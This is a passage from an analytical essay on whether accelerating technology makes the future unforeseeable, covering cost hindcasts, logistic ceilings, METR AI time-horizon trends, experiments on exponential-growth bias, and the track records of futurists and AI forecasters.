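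A similar dilemma is a stronger objection to the claim that growth by itself will make the future invisible. If growth were literally hyperbolic, no one could see past a fixed date, but nothing real can follow the formula that far. Something real may follow a curve that stays finite, but then the horizon never shrinks to zero. A defender of the argument from pace can still say that the horizon might shrink to a few months or days, as it does on the double-exponential curve. That would be alarming, but whether it happens depends entirely on K, which nobody has measured.

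### A horizon that people have measured

Weather forecasters have a real prediction horizon, and it doesn't come from growth in the thing they are forecasting. The temperature in London will stay within a familiar range next month. Even so, nobody can say today whether it will rain there in 30 days' time. The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that two almost identical states of it soon become very different, and the gap between them at first grows exponentially. Suppose a forecast starts with an error of size d, errors grow at rate λ, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches size D. Then:

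H = ln(D/d) / λ

This is the formula for exponential growth again, with D/d in place of K and λ in place of r, but here meteorologists can estimate the numbers. They do this by running the same model from slightly different starting points and measuring how quickly the forecasts diverge. If small errors double every two days, for example, and the initial error is a hundredth of the error the forecaster can tolerate, the horizon is about 13 days. Making every initial measurement twice as accurate would extend the horizon by only two days.

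The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the limit may be stricter than this. Errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in whole storm systems. Each improvement in the detail of the observations therefore extends the forecast by less than the last, and the total extension may be finite, just as 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on never exceeds 4. In that case, no improvement short of perfect observation would extend detailed forecasts beyond a few weeks.

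The limit on weather forecasting is probably the closest thing in science to Vinge's opaque wall, but it always stays a few weeks ahead of the forecaster. Forecasters can also still predict a good deal beyond it, for example that July in London will be warmer than January.

A technology can grow exponentially and still be forecast usefully. If a forecaster believes that computing per dollar doubles every two years, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.8 to 2.2 years, the forecast for 20 years ahead is a 1,024-fold increase, and the truth will lie between about 550-fold and 2,200-fold. The error in the amount is large, but the forecast of how long computing will take to reach any particular level is off by at most 10 percent. Weather is almost the reverse, because forecasts become unreliable even though the quantities hardly change. We therefore can't infer how fast forecast errors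 will grow from how fast the quantity itself grows.

Human affairs may well be chaotic too, since a close election or a single gunshot can redirect decades of history. If they are, detailed political forecasts have a horizon whether or not any technology is growing exponentially. If everything in a society happened twice as fast, forecast errors would double in half the time and the horizon would be half as many years away, though it would still cover the same number of events. This is the most defensible mathematical version of the argument from pace. Testing it would require comparing old forecasts about technology and society with what happened, to measure how quickly they go wrong.

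## How well technology trends have been extrapolated

The first two steps of the argument are that measures of technology have grown exponentially and that they will continue to. Researchers have tested both claims with hindcasts of the costs of dozens of technologies. In a hindcast, researchers give a forecasting method only the data up to some past date and score its forecasts against what happened next. This is a stricter test than fitting a curve to the full record, because a formula with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any record.

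### Hindcasts of technology costs

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, assembled between 10 and 39 years of annual cost and production figures for each of 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer, and used them to test six formulas. One was a generalized Moore's law, in which a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aeroplanes, and in which cost falls by a constant percentage every time the number of units ever made doubles.

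Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's law was almost as good because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. If total output doubles every three years, Wright's "10 percent cheaper with each doubling" and Moore's "10 percent cheaper every three years" are the same forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirmed that Wright's law is only slightly better, and found that the two laws usually miss in the same direction and by a similar amount. Agreement between them is therefore little reason for extra confidence in a forecast.

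Exponential improvement is common in these records, and computing stands out mainly for how fast it has improved, although Bill Gates once called such improvement rare and said that computing had spoiled people. But the forecasts become less precise fairly quickly. Nagy and colleagues used data ending in 2009 to forecast that solar electricity for homes would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, give or take a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, give or take a factor of about five.

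Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast such errors should grow. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a steady trend plus a random shock, and later years don't make up for a shock. The forecaster estimates the trend from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The average squared error is then proportional to:

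τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from new shocks accumulating, and the second comes from misjudging the slope, which causes more error the farther one extends the line. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so the second is larger when a forecast extends farther ahead than the data extend back.

They then made 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. The errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the formula implies, which makes a typical error at 20 years roughly nine times the error at one year. The squared errors were about twice what the simplest version of the model predicts, because good years tend to follow good years, and they adjusted the model for this. Beyond 11 years, there was some sign that progress was slightly slower than forecast.

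Solar panels, for example, cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, and the price had been falling by about 10 percent a year. The adjusted formula gives a central forecast of 15 cents for 2030, with a 95 percent range from about 2 cents to $1.18. For 2024 it gives 27 cents, with a range that goes down to 6 cents. Bulk buyers paid around 10 cents in 2024. The forecast correctly predicted that the price would fall, and the actual price was within its range, but the central forecast was more than twice the actual price.

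Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, among them crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. They judged this on each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Someone extrapolating in 1965 might well have included nuclear power. Experts went on to underestimate its costs in the United States by a factor of about three for decades. The hindcasts therefore show how well trends continue in technologies that do improve, but are less useful for predicting which technologies will improve. This limitation matters less for computing, which had been getting cheaper for most of a century.

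In the same data, technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, so forecasts of their costs become inaccurate sooner. But a typical yearly shock equals about one year of progress for milk, which gets about 2 percent cheaper a year, and about half a year for transistors, which get about 40 percent cheaper. It equals about one year for DNA sequencing and a year and a half for solar panels. Forecasts of *when* a cost will reach some level are therefore about as good for fast-improving technologies as for slow ones.

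### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Nothing grows exponentially forever, and the usual alternative is a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. If L is the ceiling and N the present amount, the growth rate is:

r(1 − N/L)

At 1 percent of the ceiling, growth is only 1 percent slower than on an exponential curve, and noise in the data easily hides the difference. Each curve in the table starts at 1 with a doubling time of about two years.

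| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

After ten years the three amounts are within about 3 percent of each other. After thirty, the largest is 34 times the smallest.

Knowing that growth has a ceiling doesn't help much in forecasting it. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, fitted exponential and logistic curves to data up to 2015 and compared the projections with wind and solar's actual shares of the world's electricity in 2023, which were 7 percent and 5.3 percent. The exponential curves were much too high, at 13 percent for wind and 12 percent for solar, and the logistic curves were too low, at 5 percent and 1.5 percent. The researchers got closer with a model that also drew on how wind and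 solar had grown in the countries that adopted them early.

The physicist Theodore Modis (2024) applies the logistic curve to history as a whole in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*. He uses 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, which he distilled from thirteen lists. Kurzweil used the same milestones in his own charts. Modis assumes that all of them are equally important, so a shorter wait until the next milestone means faster change. An exponential and a logistic curve fit the waits about equally well, except that the exponential overshoots the last wait.

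The two curves give very different forecasts, though. The exponential curve puts the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. The logistic curve puts the next two in 2033 and 2078, with change slowing from now on. Modis sees no milestone since the 1990s as important as the internet, DNA or nuclear energy, and concludes that the logistic curve is right.

This depends on who decides what counts as a milestone. A historian listing milestones in 2026 would presumably include AI, and Modis suggests a cluster of achievements including AI for 2033. His "exponential" curve is exponential in the number of milestones, not in years. Each wait between milestones is a bit less than half the one before, so the growth is hyperbolic and reaches infinity in about 2021. It is no surprise that such a curve failed, and its failure is not evidence against ordinary exponential growth.

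In the 1998 exchange over Vinge's essay, Alexander Chislenko suggested why people keep extrapolating trends that are about to slow down. He wrote that people first watched population and then energy use, both of which slowed. They next watched expansion into space, but turned to computer memory and speed before it had time to slow. He thought people pay most attention to a quantity just before it peaks, because it is the hottest trend then, and forget that they were once as excited about something else.

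Chislenko's list is a handful of cases chosen in hindsight, and computing power kept growing enormously after 1998. Still, if he is even partly right, the trends people cite in public argument are a biased sample, and extrapolating them will be less accurate than extrapolating the trends in the hindcasts.

The molecular biologist Gunther Stent had already considered the same acceleration as Kurzweil and drawn the opposite conclusion. In his 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age*, he argued that progress was so fast that it would probably reach its limits within a generation or two. He thought that many sciences have a finite subject matter, and that people who grow up in comfort lose the drive to master nature. He considered his own field nearly finished, but within a decade biologists had learned to splice genes and read DNA efficiently.

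Stent had no better evidence for a ceiling than Kurzweil had against one. Early in a logistic curve, the data fit both views, so any estimate of where the ceiling is must rest on other evidence, such as physics or the cost of research.

### What it takes to keep a trend going

As Harris summarizes it, *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, argues that Moore's law held between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry put vastly more money and people into research. By one leading estimate, the productivity of that research fell eighteen-fold over the period, or by half about every ten years. The industry therefore had to double its effort every decade to keep the same doubling time for chips. The curve stayed smooth because effort rose as productivity fell, so anyone who extrapolates it is also assuming, usually without noticing, that effort will keep growing.

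Effort can't outgrow the economy forever, so there is good reason to expect such trends to slow. But commenters on Harris's summary pointed to economic models in which growth turns hyperbolic despite diminishing returns, because AI can do most of the work, including research, and money buys more AI workers. Whether the trends slow therefore depends mainly on whether machines can supply the extra effort. We can't tell from the history of Moore's law, because people did most of that research.

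In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann complained that enthusiasts simply apply Moore's law to other fields. His best example is communication between brains and computers. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute by thought, and four years later they could send 40 bits a minute, or five letters. The argument was that if this rate of progress continued, such communication would be as fast as speech by 2020.

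The date doesn't follow from the data. Twenty-fold growth every four years would have passed the speed of speech by about 2013, while adding 38 bits every four years would have given only about 22 letters per minute in 2020. To get from five letters to the speed of conversation in 14 years, the rate would have to double about every two years, which is the Moore's law figure. Two measurements also give a slope without showing how much it varies, and Farmer and Lafond's full error formula needs at least five.

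In 2020 researchers reported that a paralysed man with implanted electrodes produced about 90 letters per minute by imagining writing by hand. That is 18 times the 2006 speed and perhaps an eighth of the speed of conversation. In 2023 two teams in California decoded attempted speech at 62 and 78 words per minute, about half of conversational speed, and results published through 2025 were still slower than conversation.

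The extrapolation failed, but it came closer than Nordmann expected. He dismissed the vision as fantastic because sending each bit took great concentration. Engineers partly got around this by decoding the movements people attempt when they write or speak. The speed doubled about every three years, and a forecaster who had allowed for an error of a decade would have been right.

### AI trends and changes of slope

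The modern version of the argument depends mostly on AI, where the records are short. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures each model's time horizon. A model with a five-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human expert five hours. Most of the tasks METR uses involve software.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, extrapolated this trend in January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours. It had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She suspected that growth had sped up and guessed 24 hours. By March, a new model had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, and her forecasts already felt much too conservative to her, as she reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). But the 95 percent interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so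 its horizon could have been barely longer than January's best or already above her year-end forecast.

The time-horizon scale also appears to be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. If that is right, a constant doubling time can hide an acceleration, because the later doublings required more improvement than the early ones.

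It is also unclear how far the trend applies outside tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

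Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated horizons with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated figure is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which is a lag of only two and a half years if the horizon doubles every six months. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which is more serious for the forecasters because it means the horizon for real work is growing more slowly, in addition to having started later.

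Other evidence suggests that the slope has increased. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the new rate is 1.9 times the old on an index that combines many benchmarks (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI's own contribution to the research accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. Outsiders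 can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Google DeepMind, on the other hand, reported in October 2026 that its own index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, even though AI was writing most of the company's production code. Both reports could be accurate, because they cover different companies and use different indices. The cost of AI has fallen faster than that of any technology in the hindcasts. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about 13 each year. The cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in Farmer and Lafond's data, fell by a factor of a little over two each year.

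A change in a trend's slope changes a forecast much more than a one-off jump does. If AI makes a jump worth six months of progress and then continues at its old rate, every later milestone arrives six months early. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that public models alone could be read as a one-off jump, while Anthropic's unreleased models point to a steeper slope. If the slope has doubled, a milestone that was six years away is now three years away. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3, which would put that milestone about four and a half years or two years away, respectively.

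Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts improved as they used more years of past data, up to the 16 years they could test, so a forecaster should usually rely on a long record rather than only the most recent years. But sometimes the long-run trend stops holding. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimated that sequencing a human genome cost $95 million in 2001 and $7 million in 2007. Continuing that trend gives about $500,000 for 2013. After new machines arrived, the cost fell twenty-fold in a single year, and by 2013 it was about $5,000.

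Forecasters of rocket launch costs face the same choice today. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that costs began falling faster, relative to the amount launched, around 2010. Its central scenario therefore uses growth since 2010, and projects that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 now to $300 in 2040. It also includes a more optimistic scenario based on a 10-year window and a more cautious one based on a 30-year window.

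The argument from pace requires the rate of exponential growth to keep rising without limit, because only then does an observer's horizon shrink toward zero. If the rate doubles once, the horizon halves and then stays the same. METR has evidence of one rise over about a year, which is as consistent with a single lasting change as with the start of an endless series of rises.

### From a number to a world

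Even a forecaster who gets the number exactly right must still work out how different the world will be. A January 2018 post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, points out that computing power had grown about ten-billion-fold over several decades. It says this was a big deal but did not fundamentally change human existence. People don't value computing for its own sake, and each further doubling does less for the things they do value, such as health.

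Nordmann makes a similar comparison within his family. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear weapons, and an 80 percent fall in child mortality in industrialized countries. Nordmann was born in 1956 and lived through nearly all of Moore's law, but he thinks he saw less change than she did. Readers replied with long lists of what he had left out, from heart pacemakers to the web, but there is no agreed way to add up such lists. Computing grew ten-billion-fold, and people can still argue about whether life changed more or less than before, so step 3, which infers unprecedented change from the growth of a number, doesn't automatically follow.

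The Princeton post uses chess as its example from AI. Chess programs' ratings rose almost linearly for more than 30 years, while their computing power grew exponentially. If designing better machines follows the same pattern, each gain in a machine's intelligence would help less with the next, and Good's intelligence explosion would fizzle. Harris reports that Thorstad makes the same argument from research on Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

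The chess example is weaker than it looks because chess ratings use a logarithmic scale. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and 800 points means about a hundred to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about ten every decade, which is exponential growth. The slope of the line also didn't change when a computer beat the world champion in the 1990s. The shape of a trend therefore doesn't determine how sudden or large its effects are.

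### Three schools and a dilemma

Some of the confusion about trends comes from people combining views that don't fit together. Yudkowsky divides singularity thinking into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one:

- **Accelerating Change.** The core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the future will bring more of it than people's experience suggests. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive, including AI.
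- **Event Horizon.** The core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that predicting such a mind takes an equally smart one, so the future after that is absolutely unpredictable.
- **Intelligence Explosion.** The core claim is that smarter minds can build still smarter ones. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence surges upward until it reaches physical limits.

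The strong claims conflict because the strong Event Horizon claim rules out predicting what superhuman minds will do. Forecasters make such a prediction when they extend Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI, and also when they say that intelligence will surge until it hits physical limits.

Growth curves give a reason to expect an unimaginable future only if the trend holds. But if it holds, people know something important about the future they supposedly can't imagine.

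The second half needs some qualification. A trend can fail by speeding up, as genome sequencing did, in which case the upheaval comes early. One can also expect superhuman machines without extrapolating a trend, as Good did. But in both cases, there must be a reason to expect acceleration or superior minds that doesn't come from the old trend. If the trend levels off, the pace of change no longer supports the claim that the future is unimaginable.

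The best reply is that people who know a number may still know very little about its consequences. Somebody who knew in 2001 exactly how cheap it would become to read DNA could have predicted more genetic research and better diagnosis of inherited diseases. Even with that knowledge, probably few people would have predicted that millions would buy DNA tests out of curiosity about their ancestors, or that police in California would use a genealogy website in 2018 to find a serial killer through his distant cousins.

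This reply is correct, and it means that even a perfect record of extrapolation would leave much of the future unforeseen. But it doesn't show that the future is unimaginable. Accurate numerical forecasts would still let us rule out some possibilities. Someone who knew the price of DNA tests in advance could have been sure that cost would not confine them to the rich. And perhaps nobody had thought of the police method in 2001, but a detective at the time would have understood it within a few minutes of hearing it explained.

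## How well people foresee fast change

Kurzweil says people take an "intuitive linear" view, expecting steady growth when the real growth is exponential. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested for this error by showing people the start of a growing series and asking them to continue it.

### Whether intuition is linear

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published what was apparently the first such experiment. A typical series from this research, which Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, use as an illustration, gives an index for five successive years:

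3, 7, 20, 55, 148

Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five years after the last one the index should be 22,026. Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extend series like this by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct value, or below about 2,200 in this case. Neither explaining exponential growth beforehand nor daily experience with growing quantities improved their answers.

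Wagenaar and Sagaria found that a simple formula described the answers well. If the true series multiplies by e^b each year, people continue it as if it multiplied by:

α e^(βb)

A person who predicted accurately would have α = 1 and β = 1. For most people, β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and about 0.04 when they saw a graph. α varied from person to person. In the example, someone with α = 1 and β = 0.2 perceives growth of 172 percent a year as 22 percent, and predicts about 400.

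A person who repeats the last yearly rise, which was 93, predicts 613. Both answers are far too low, so it is hard to tell from a rising series whether people extend a straight line or an exponential curve that is much too flat. To distinguish these, Timmers and Wagenaar used a falling series, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403, where the correct value five years later is 3. The last yearly drop was 694, so a straight line would fall below zero within a year. Their subjects, students in Utrecht, mostly predicted too slow a decline. This means intuition can't be strictly linear, though it does neglect most of the compounding in a rising series.

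In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, the economists Levy and Tasoff measured how much people neglect compounding. They gave 569 American adults ten questions about investments, paid them for accuracy, and let them take up to a week at home with any tools they liked. One question amounted to asking what $100 becomes after 20 periods at 10 percent interest. The answer is $673, and someone who ignores interest on interest would say $300. They scored each person from 0, for ignoring compounding completely, to 1, for getting it right. A third of the subjects scored 0 and 4 percent scored 1. The median was 0.53, which corresponds to an answer of about $375 to the $100 question.

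So Kurzweil's "intuitive linear" view describes about a third of people almost exactly and most of the others roughly. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that households that underestimate exponential growth more also borrow more and save less, after allowing for many other differences between households. In Levy and Tasoff's sample, a score of 1 instead of 0 was associated with 55 to 90 percent more accumulated assets. Having savings may itself improve people's understanding of exponential growth, since they see interest compound, and this may explain some of the association.

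### What reduces the error

Several obvious remedies do little. Levy and Tasoff gave some subjects a graph of $100 growing at the relevant interest rate over an adjustable time span, but the graph had no effect. Wagenaar and Timmers found that longer series don't help either, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978). Cordes, Foltice and Langer point out in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* that a calculator can fix arithmetic but not a misunderstanding of the problem. Their subjects also strongly overestimated their own accuracy.

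People can know about the bias and still have it. During the first COVID-19 lockdown, Schonger and Sele told Swiss university students that a country had 974 cases of a disease, growing by 26 percent a day (*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 2020). The correct figure after 30 days was about a million, but the students' median guess was 15,000, and 90 percent guessed too low. Yet 83 percent of the same group thought that most other participants had guessed too low (*Intuition and exponential growth*, 2021).

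Students were much more accurate when asked how long growth would take than when asked how many cases there would be. Growth of 26 percent a day means doubling every three days, and students told the doubling time gave a median guess of 256,000 cases. Other students were asked how long the country would take to reach a million cases. Their median answer was the correct one, 30 days, whether they were told the growth rate or the doubling time. People often guess round numbers like 30, but when the correct answer was 80 days, the medians were 90 and 80, so luck can't explain much of the accuracy. This fits the statistical hindcasts, in which forecasts of dates were more accurate than forecasts of amounts.

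Falling series also make fast change easier to foresee. In Timmers and Wagenaar's experiment, the best quarter of the students answered about correctly, probably because the numbers they saw had already fallen most of the way to the answer. This suggests that someone who struggles to imagine a millionfold increase in computing per dollar could instead think about the price of a fixed amount of computing, which falls toward zero.

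Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, tested ways to correct this error while cases were rising. In March 2020 they asked Americans to recall the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. The answers were too high for the early days and too low for the latest ones, and underestimated the growth by 46 percent. In another experiment, a three-sentence warning that cases double every three days made estimates noticeably less linear. In a third, participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. Half did so in five three-day steps, and their final estimates were 173 percent higher than those of people who estimated the number directly. Both the warning and the steps also increased support for social distancing.

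Growth in confirmed US cases then slowed. Doubling every three days would have produced a 32-fold increase over the 15 days from 24 March to 8 April, but cases rose only about eight-fold, partly because people were staying at home. A participant who had completely overcome the bias would have overestimated the increase by a factor of about four.

These experiments support the critics who say the barrier is in our models rather than in the world. If exponential growth makes the future seem unimaginable, restating the problem or working through it in steps removes much of the difficulty. But the experimenters supplied the rule of growth and usually told people to assume it would continue. Real forecasters have to decide whether it will continue and what it will lead to, and they can't answer those questions by calculation.

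### Clarke's two failures

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke thought forecasters fail in two ways. In his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future* he described a failure of nerve, in which the forecaster has all the relevant facts but can't accept where they lead. His examples include the American astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued shortly before the Wright brothers flew that no known combination of materials, machinery and forces would make a practical flying machine. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte declared that people would never learn what the stars are made of, but within thirty years physicists were reading their composition from the spectrum of their light.

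In a failure of nerve, people have conceived of an event but do not predict it, as with Newcomb and flying machines. People who suffer a failure of imagination usually have not conceived of the event, as with Comte and spectroscopy.

Clarke also listed things that people had expected long before they arrived, or still expected, including flying machines, submarines, spaceships, robots, immortality and telepathy. A second list held things that as far as he knew nobody had foreseen much in advance, including X-rays, photography, sound recording, nuclear energy and the transistor. The second list is a serious problem for the view that futurists have thought of most of the possibilities. But Clarke chose the items himself, so the relative length of the lists doesn't measure how often people foresee new technology.

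### Scoring the futurists

Clarke's own forecasts are now old enough to score. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, collected predictions by Clarke, Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein, the three leading science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. They scored only those made outside the writers' fiction. Karnofsky (2022), who commissioned the work, writes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems Fine* that he wanted people who were not "just selected on those who are famous because they got things right", and these three became famous for entertaining fiction.

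| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Correct, leaving out ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% |
| Heinlein | 13 | 22 | 7 | 37% |

A writer who describes a specific invention is picking one possibility out of a great many, so a coin toss is the wrong comparison for these figures. Being right almost half the time can be impressive, but not if the predictions were easy, and the percentages count safe and daring predictions equally. Clarke supplied about three-quarters of the scorable predictions, so the overall result mostly reflects his record.

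Graders disagree widely about how accurate Kurzweil's predictions have been. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009, 2019 and later years. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split the 2019 chapter into 105 predictions and asked volunteers to grade them. They rated 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent undecidable, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false. In a similar earlier exercise, a little over 40 percent of the predictions for 2009 were rated true or weakly true, so accuracy fell by almost half when the forecast went from ten years to twenty.

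Kurzweil has claimed that 86 percent of his predictions were right, counting 115 of 147 as correct and 12 more as essentially correct. The programmer Dan Luu got 7 percent in *Futurist predictions* when he checked a Wikipedia list that a supporter had cited for the 86 percent figure. Grades depend on the grader's judgment when predictions contain words like "routinely" and "most", and a list that splits one paragraph into six claims can count a single mistake six times.

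Luu's other results show that a percentage alone is a poor measure of forecasting skill, because anyone can score well by making only conservative predictions. The best score in his comparison was 100 percent, for the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly bets against other people's bad predictions and makes very conservative ones of his own. Luu took his futurists from a Wikipedia list, but when all of them scored badly he added better forecasters from memory, and he admits that this introduces biases. His finding that deep knowledge of a field leads to better predictions than relying on one big idea is therefore plausible but not established.

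Luu's account of how Kurzweil went wrong is better supported. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding "almost a half a year every year" to human life, and that within ten years it would add more than a year every year. Luu gives the actual gains as 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, with growth roughly linear or slowing. American life expectancy hardly moved between 2010 and 2019. Kurzweil's error was the opposite of that made by the experimental subjects, who took exponential growth to be linear.

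Judging predictions strictly by date also hides those that came true soon afterwards. Kurzweil predicted that in 2019 people would be starting to have relationships with automated personalities, as companions, teachers and lovers. That was mostly false in 2019 and is plainly true in 2026. He also expected that by 2019 a $1,000 computer would match the computing power of the brain, which he put at 20 million billion calculations per second. Even on a generous count, computers at about that price fell short by a factor of a hundred. The talking machines came only a few years late, although he had tied them to that hardware figure. The wrong number hurt this prediction less than one would expect, and getting a number right likewise guarantees less about the rest of a forecast than one would expect.

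### Vinge's date

In a paper presented at the end of March 1993, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a model with broad knowledge that still made elementary mistakes. The thirty-year prediction probably failed, unless "the means" includes methods that later engineers only had to scale up. His wider window, from 2005 to 2030, has four years left.

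By December 2026, machines exceed the best humans at some of the hardest intellectual work. In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Live Science. A mathematician who was working on the problem with another company's AI disputes the credit for the method. Yet present systems don't surpass people at *all* intellectual activities, as Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine requires. Epoch AI reported in October that two leading models, asked to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, achieved 15 percent and 2 percent of the human method's gain.

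Vinge's forecast has been neither confirmed nor refuted, and it has held up well for one made in 1993, when the web was barely public, though its 25-year window made it easier to get right. If the event happens in 2029, that will show that Vinge was right about the date, but not that the event makes the future impossible to foresee.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests) said 2047. How seriously to take these dates depends on how accurate such panels have been so far.

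### Forecasts of AI milestones

Forecasters have so far greatly underestimated the speed of AI progress. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts in AI and other fields spent months forecasting and arguing with each other. In 2025 it scored the questions that had come due. Four concerned AI. Three of these were about benchmarks, and the fourth was about winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold by 2025, and the experts 8.6 percent. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Across the four questions, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and the experts 24.6 percent.

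The four questions are not independent tests because they all concern AI, and a single surprise about its pace would make all four forecasts wrong. But other forecasts also underestimated AI progress. Around the start of 2025, the institute asked biosecurity experts when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median answer was after 2030. The institute and the testing group SecureBio found that a model released in April 2025 had already done so.

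The largest miss may come from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023. The combined forecast gave an even chance that AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by about 2050. It took less than three years. One early success can't refute the forecast by itself, since an even chance within 27 years leaves some probability for the first three, but it counts for more as part of a pattern.

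People sometimes overestimate the pace of change and sometimes underestimate it. In April 2024 Elon Musk said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the following year, and it did not. Forecasters did much better over short spans. In a survey that the group AI Digest ran around the beginning of 2025, predictions for benchmark scores at the end of that year were fairly close, and some were too high, though respondents greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

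The psychologists' explanation doesn't fit the people in these surveys very well, because they knew what exponential growth is and had calculators, past data and plenty of time. Their mistake looks more like Clarke's failure of nerve. They had all considered a machine winning at the olympiad, since the organizers had written a question about it, but they didn't believe it would happen so soon. It would be unfair to criticize them too much for this, because it is easier to recommend boldness in hindsight. Someone who had been as bold about life expectancy in 2001 would have agreed with Kurzweil, whose forecast turned out to be wrong.

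The forecasters' error was about timing, which matters for the argument from pace. Within about four years, AI had advanced faster than the best available forecasters predicted, which is some evidence that they can predict the *dates* of AI milestones only a short way ahead. They had still described the milestones in advance, in enough detail for somebody to score their forecasts.

### The induction from past surprise

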